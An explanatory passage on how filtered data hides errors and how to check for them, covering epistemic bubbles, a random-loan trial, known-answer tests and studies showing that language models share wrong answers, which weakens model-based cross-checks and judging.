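Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways a group can lack outside views. In an *epistemic bubble*, other sources are missing. Someone who gets all their news from friends who are professors of aesthetics may hear about every new opera but miss their country's slide into fascism, even if everything the friends report is true. In an *echo chamber*, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so they may hear opposing views but dismiss them.

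A bubble can also create a hidden form of bootstrapping. Suppose someone believes that the Paleo diet is best and chooses advisers because they believe it too. Even if each adviser reached that view independently, their agreement is no further evidence for it. Anyone who disagreed would not have been chosen, so the procedure could have had only one result, as with Roxanne's gauge.

Nguyen argues that it is fairly easy to break a bubble by supplying the missing information. But the same information may strengthen an echo chamber. If members expect outsiders to deny the group's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true, a denial gives them no reason to change their minds. If their leaders predicted the denial, it may even make them trust those leaders more.

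Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, objects that bubbles are harder to break than this suggests, because people need shared background knowledge to understand new information. "There is milk in the fridge" might mean that there is enough for a coffee or that someone still has to wipe up a spill, and housemates usually know which is meant. Someone who reads a post from an unfamiliar community may misunderstand it, or not see why it matters, even if they have no reason to distrust the writer. Pollock concludes that people can widen their bubbles but never escape them entirely.

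Gemini 3 failed in a different way when it classified Karpathy's news articles as fake, because it could interpret them but rated their content as too unlikely. Independent evidence can therefore correct a learner's errors only if the learner receives it, can interpret it and treats it as credible.

### Thirty loans at random

The lender in the earlier example rejects everyone with an irregular income because it believes that 40% of them would default. It could test this belief by lending to 30 randomly chosen rejected applicants.

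Suppose the lender makes 30 loans to people without regular incomes. If 40% of such borrowers would default, the lender should expect about 12 defaults, and the chance of three or fewer is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of three or fewer is about 65%. These 30 loans can therefore refute the belief that 40% would default, which the lender couldn't test even with thousands of loans to people with regular incomes.

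A smaller error would take more loans to detect. Lending is profitable if fewer than one borrower in six defaults. If the true rate were one in six, a sample of 30 would still produce three or fewer defaults 24% of the time, so three defaults in 30 loans wouldn't show that these loans are worth making. If 15 out of 150 borrowers defaulted, the lender could be more confident, because a rate of one in six would produce so few defaults only about 1.5% of the time.

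The lender estimates that each $100 loan in the trial loses $14 on average, so it expects 30 loans to cost $420. If all 30 borrowers defaulted, the trial would cost $1,500. At the true default rate of 10%, the trial makes an average profit of $120, and approving everyone afterwards adds $1,200 for every 1,000 applicants. The lender learns nothing until the loans fall due.

The choice has to be random. If loan officers pick the 30 most promising applicants, they add a second filter and will probably underestimate the default rate of the whole group. Even a random choice among applicants gives no information about people who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

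Signet Bank ran a larger experiment of this kind in the early 1990s, as Provost and Fawcett describe in *Data Science for Business* (2013). The bank wanted to predict which customers would be profitable on different credit-card terms, but it had data only on the terms it already offered, so it offered various terms to customers at random. The share of card balances that went unpaid rose from 2.9% to almost 6%, and the losses lasted for several years. The models the bank built from the results eventually made the card business so profitable that Signet spun it off as Capital One.

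### Other kinds of outside evidence

An independent sample can come from random trials or from surveying the same population by a different method, as was done with the carefully drawn panel for COVID-19 vaccination. Such a sample lets researchers measure p(x) directly, but it is often expensive to collect.

Records of how the data was collected are easier to check, if someone kept them. They can reveal a filter that may not be detectable from the filtered data alone. For example, the lender's files show which applicants it has no repayment data for, but not whether they would have repaid.

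In a *known-answer test*, the tester sends cases through a filter, or asks a model questions, already knowing what should come back. Suppose a company sends 25 test messages with attachments and 25 without to find out what its email filter blocks. Five with attachments and 24 without arrive, so the estimated values of s are 20% and 96%, respectively.

The company's inbox contains 20 real messages with attachments and 480 without. Dividing these counts by the estimates of s suggests that people sent about 100 with attachments and 500 without. Messages with attachments would then be about 17% of those sent, compared with 4% of those that arrived. Because the test used only 25 messages of each kind, the true number sent with attachments could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 300.

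Testers can check a learned system in a similar way by asking it questions on a subject that may be missing, like those that exposed the gaps in biology and Rust. This method finds only the gaps that testers think to look for.

Each kind of evidence can share the original filter:

| Evidence | When it shares the filter |
|---|---|
| Independent sample | The same people or cases are hard to reach by both routes |
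| Records of data collection | Cases disappeared before anyone started keeping records |
| Known-answer test | The tester learned the subject from the same filtered material |
| Second model | Its training data passed through the same filter, or came from the first model |

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is often the easiest check to add, and it helped Tan and colleagues detect errors that a model made consistently. It helps less if the two models often make the same mistakes.

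Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
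| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

If someone uses disagreement between two typical models from the first row as a warning, they will get no warning in 60 of every 100 cases where both models are wrong, because the models give the same wrong answer. If the models chose their answers at random, this would happen in only 33.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model's name can be a poor guide to its independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

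Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models.

Independent models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match anyway. They then scored the pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is the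 level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

They also measured how different the models were by compressing their answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program can store their answers together in less space. After they adjusted for how often each character appeared, the most similar group of model pairs had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the most different group. Choosing models that write differently may roughly halve the excess of shared failures, but it doesn't remove it. Comparing only the meaning of the answers didn't help, since the two groups then scored 0.141 and 0.139.

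The adjustment may hide some of the errors that matter most here. If a filter had led all 38 models to the same false answer, that answer would look like an ordinary tempting mistake because the other 36 models also gave it, and the adjustment would treat much of the pair's agreement on it as chance.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone. But higher correlation makes a second or third opinion much less useful. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the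 error by 15% when the correlation is 0.77 and by 53% when it is 0.2.

A vote among many models can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

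On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and the study presents this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A user who doesn't know the law also has no way to tell which model to believe.

None of these studies separates errors caused by filtered training data from other shared errors. A second model is more useful for finding a filter if it is known to have trained on the material the first may lack, like the unfiltered model Marosi and Antal used for comparison.
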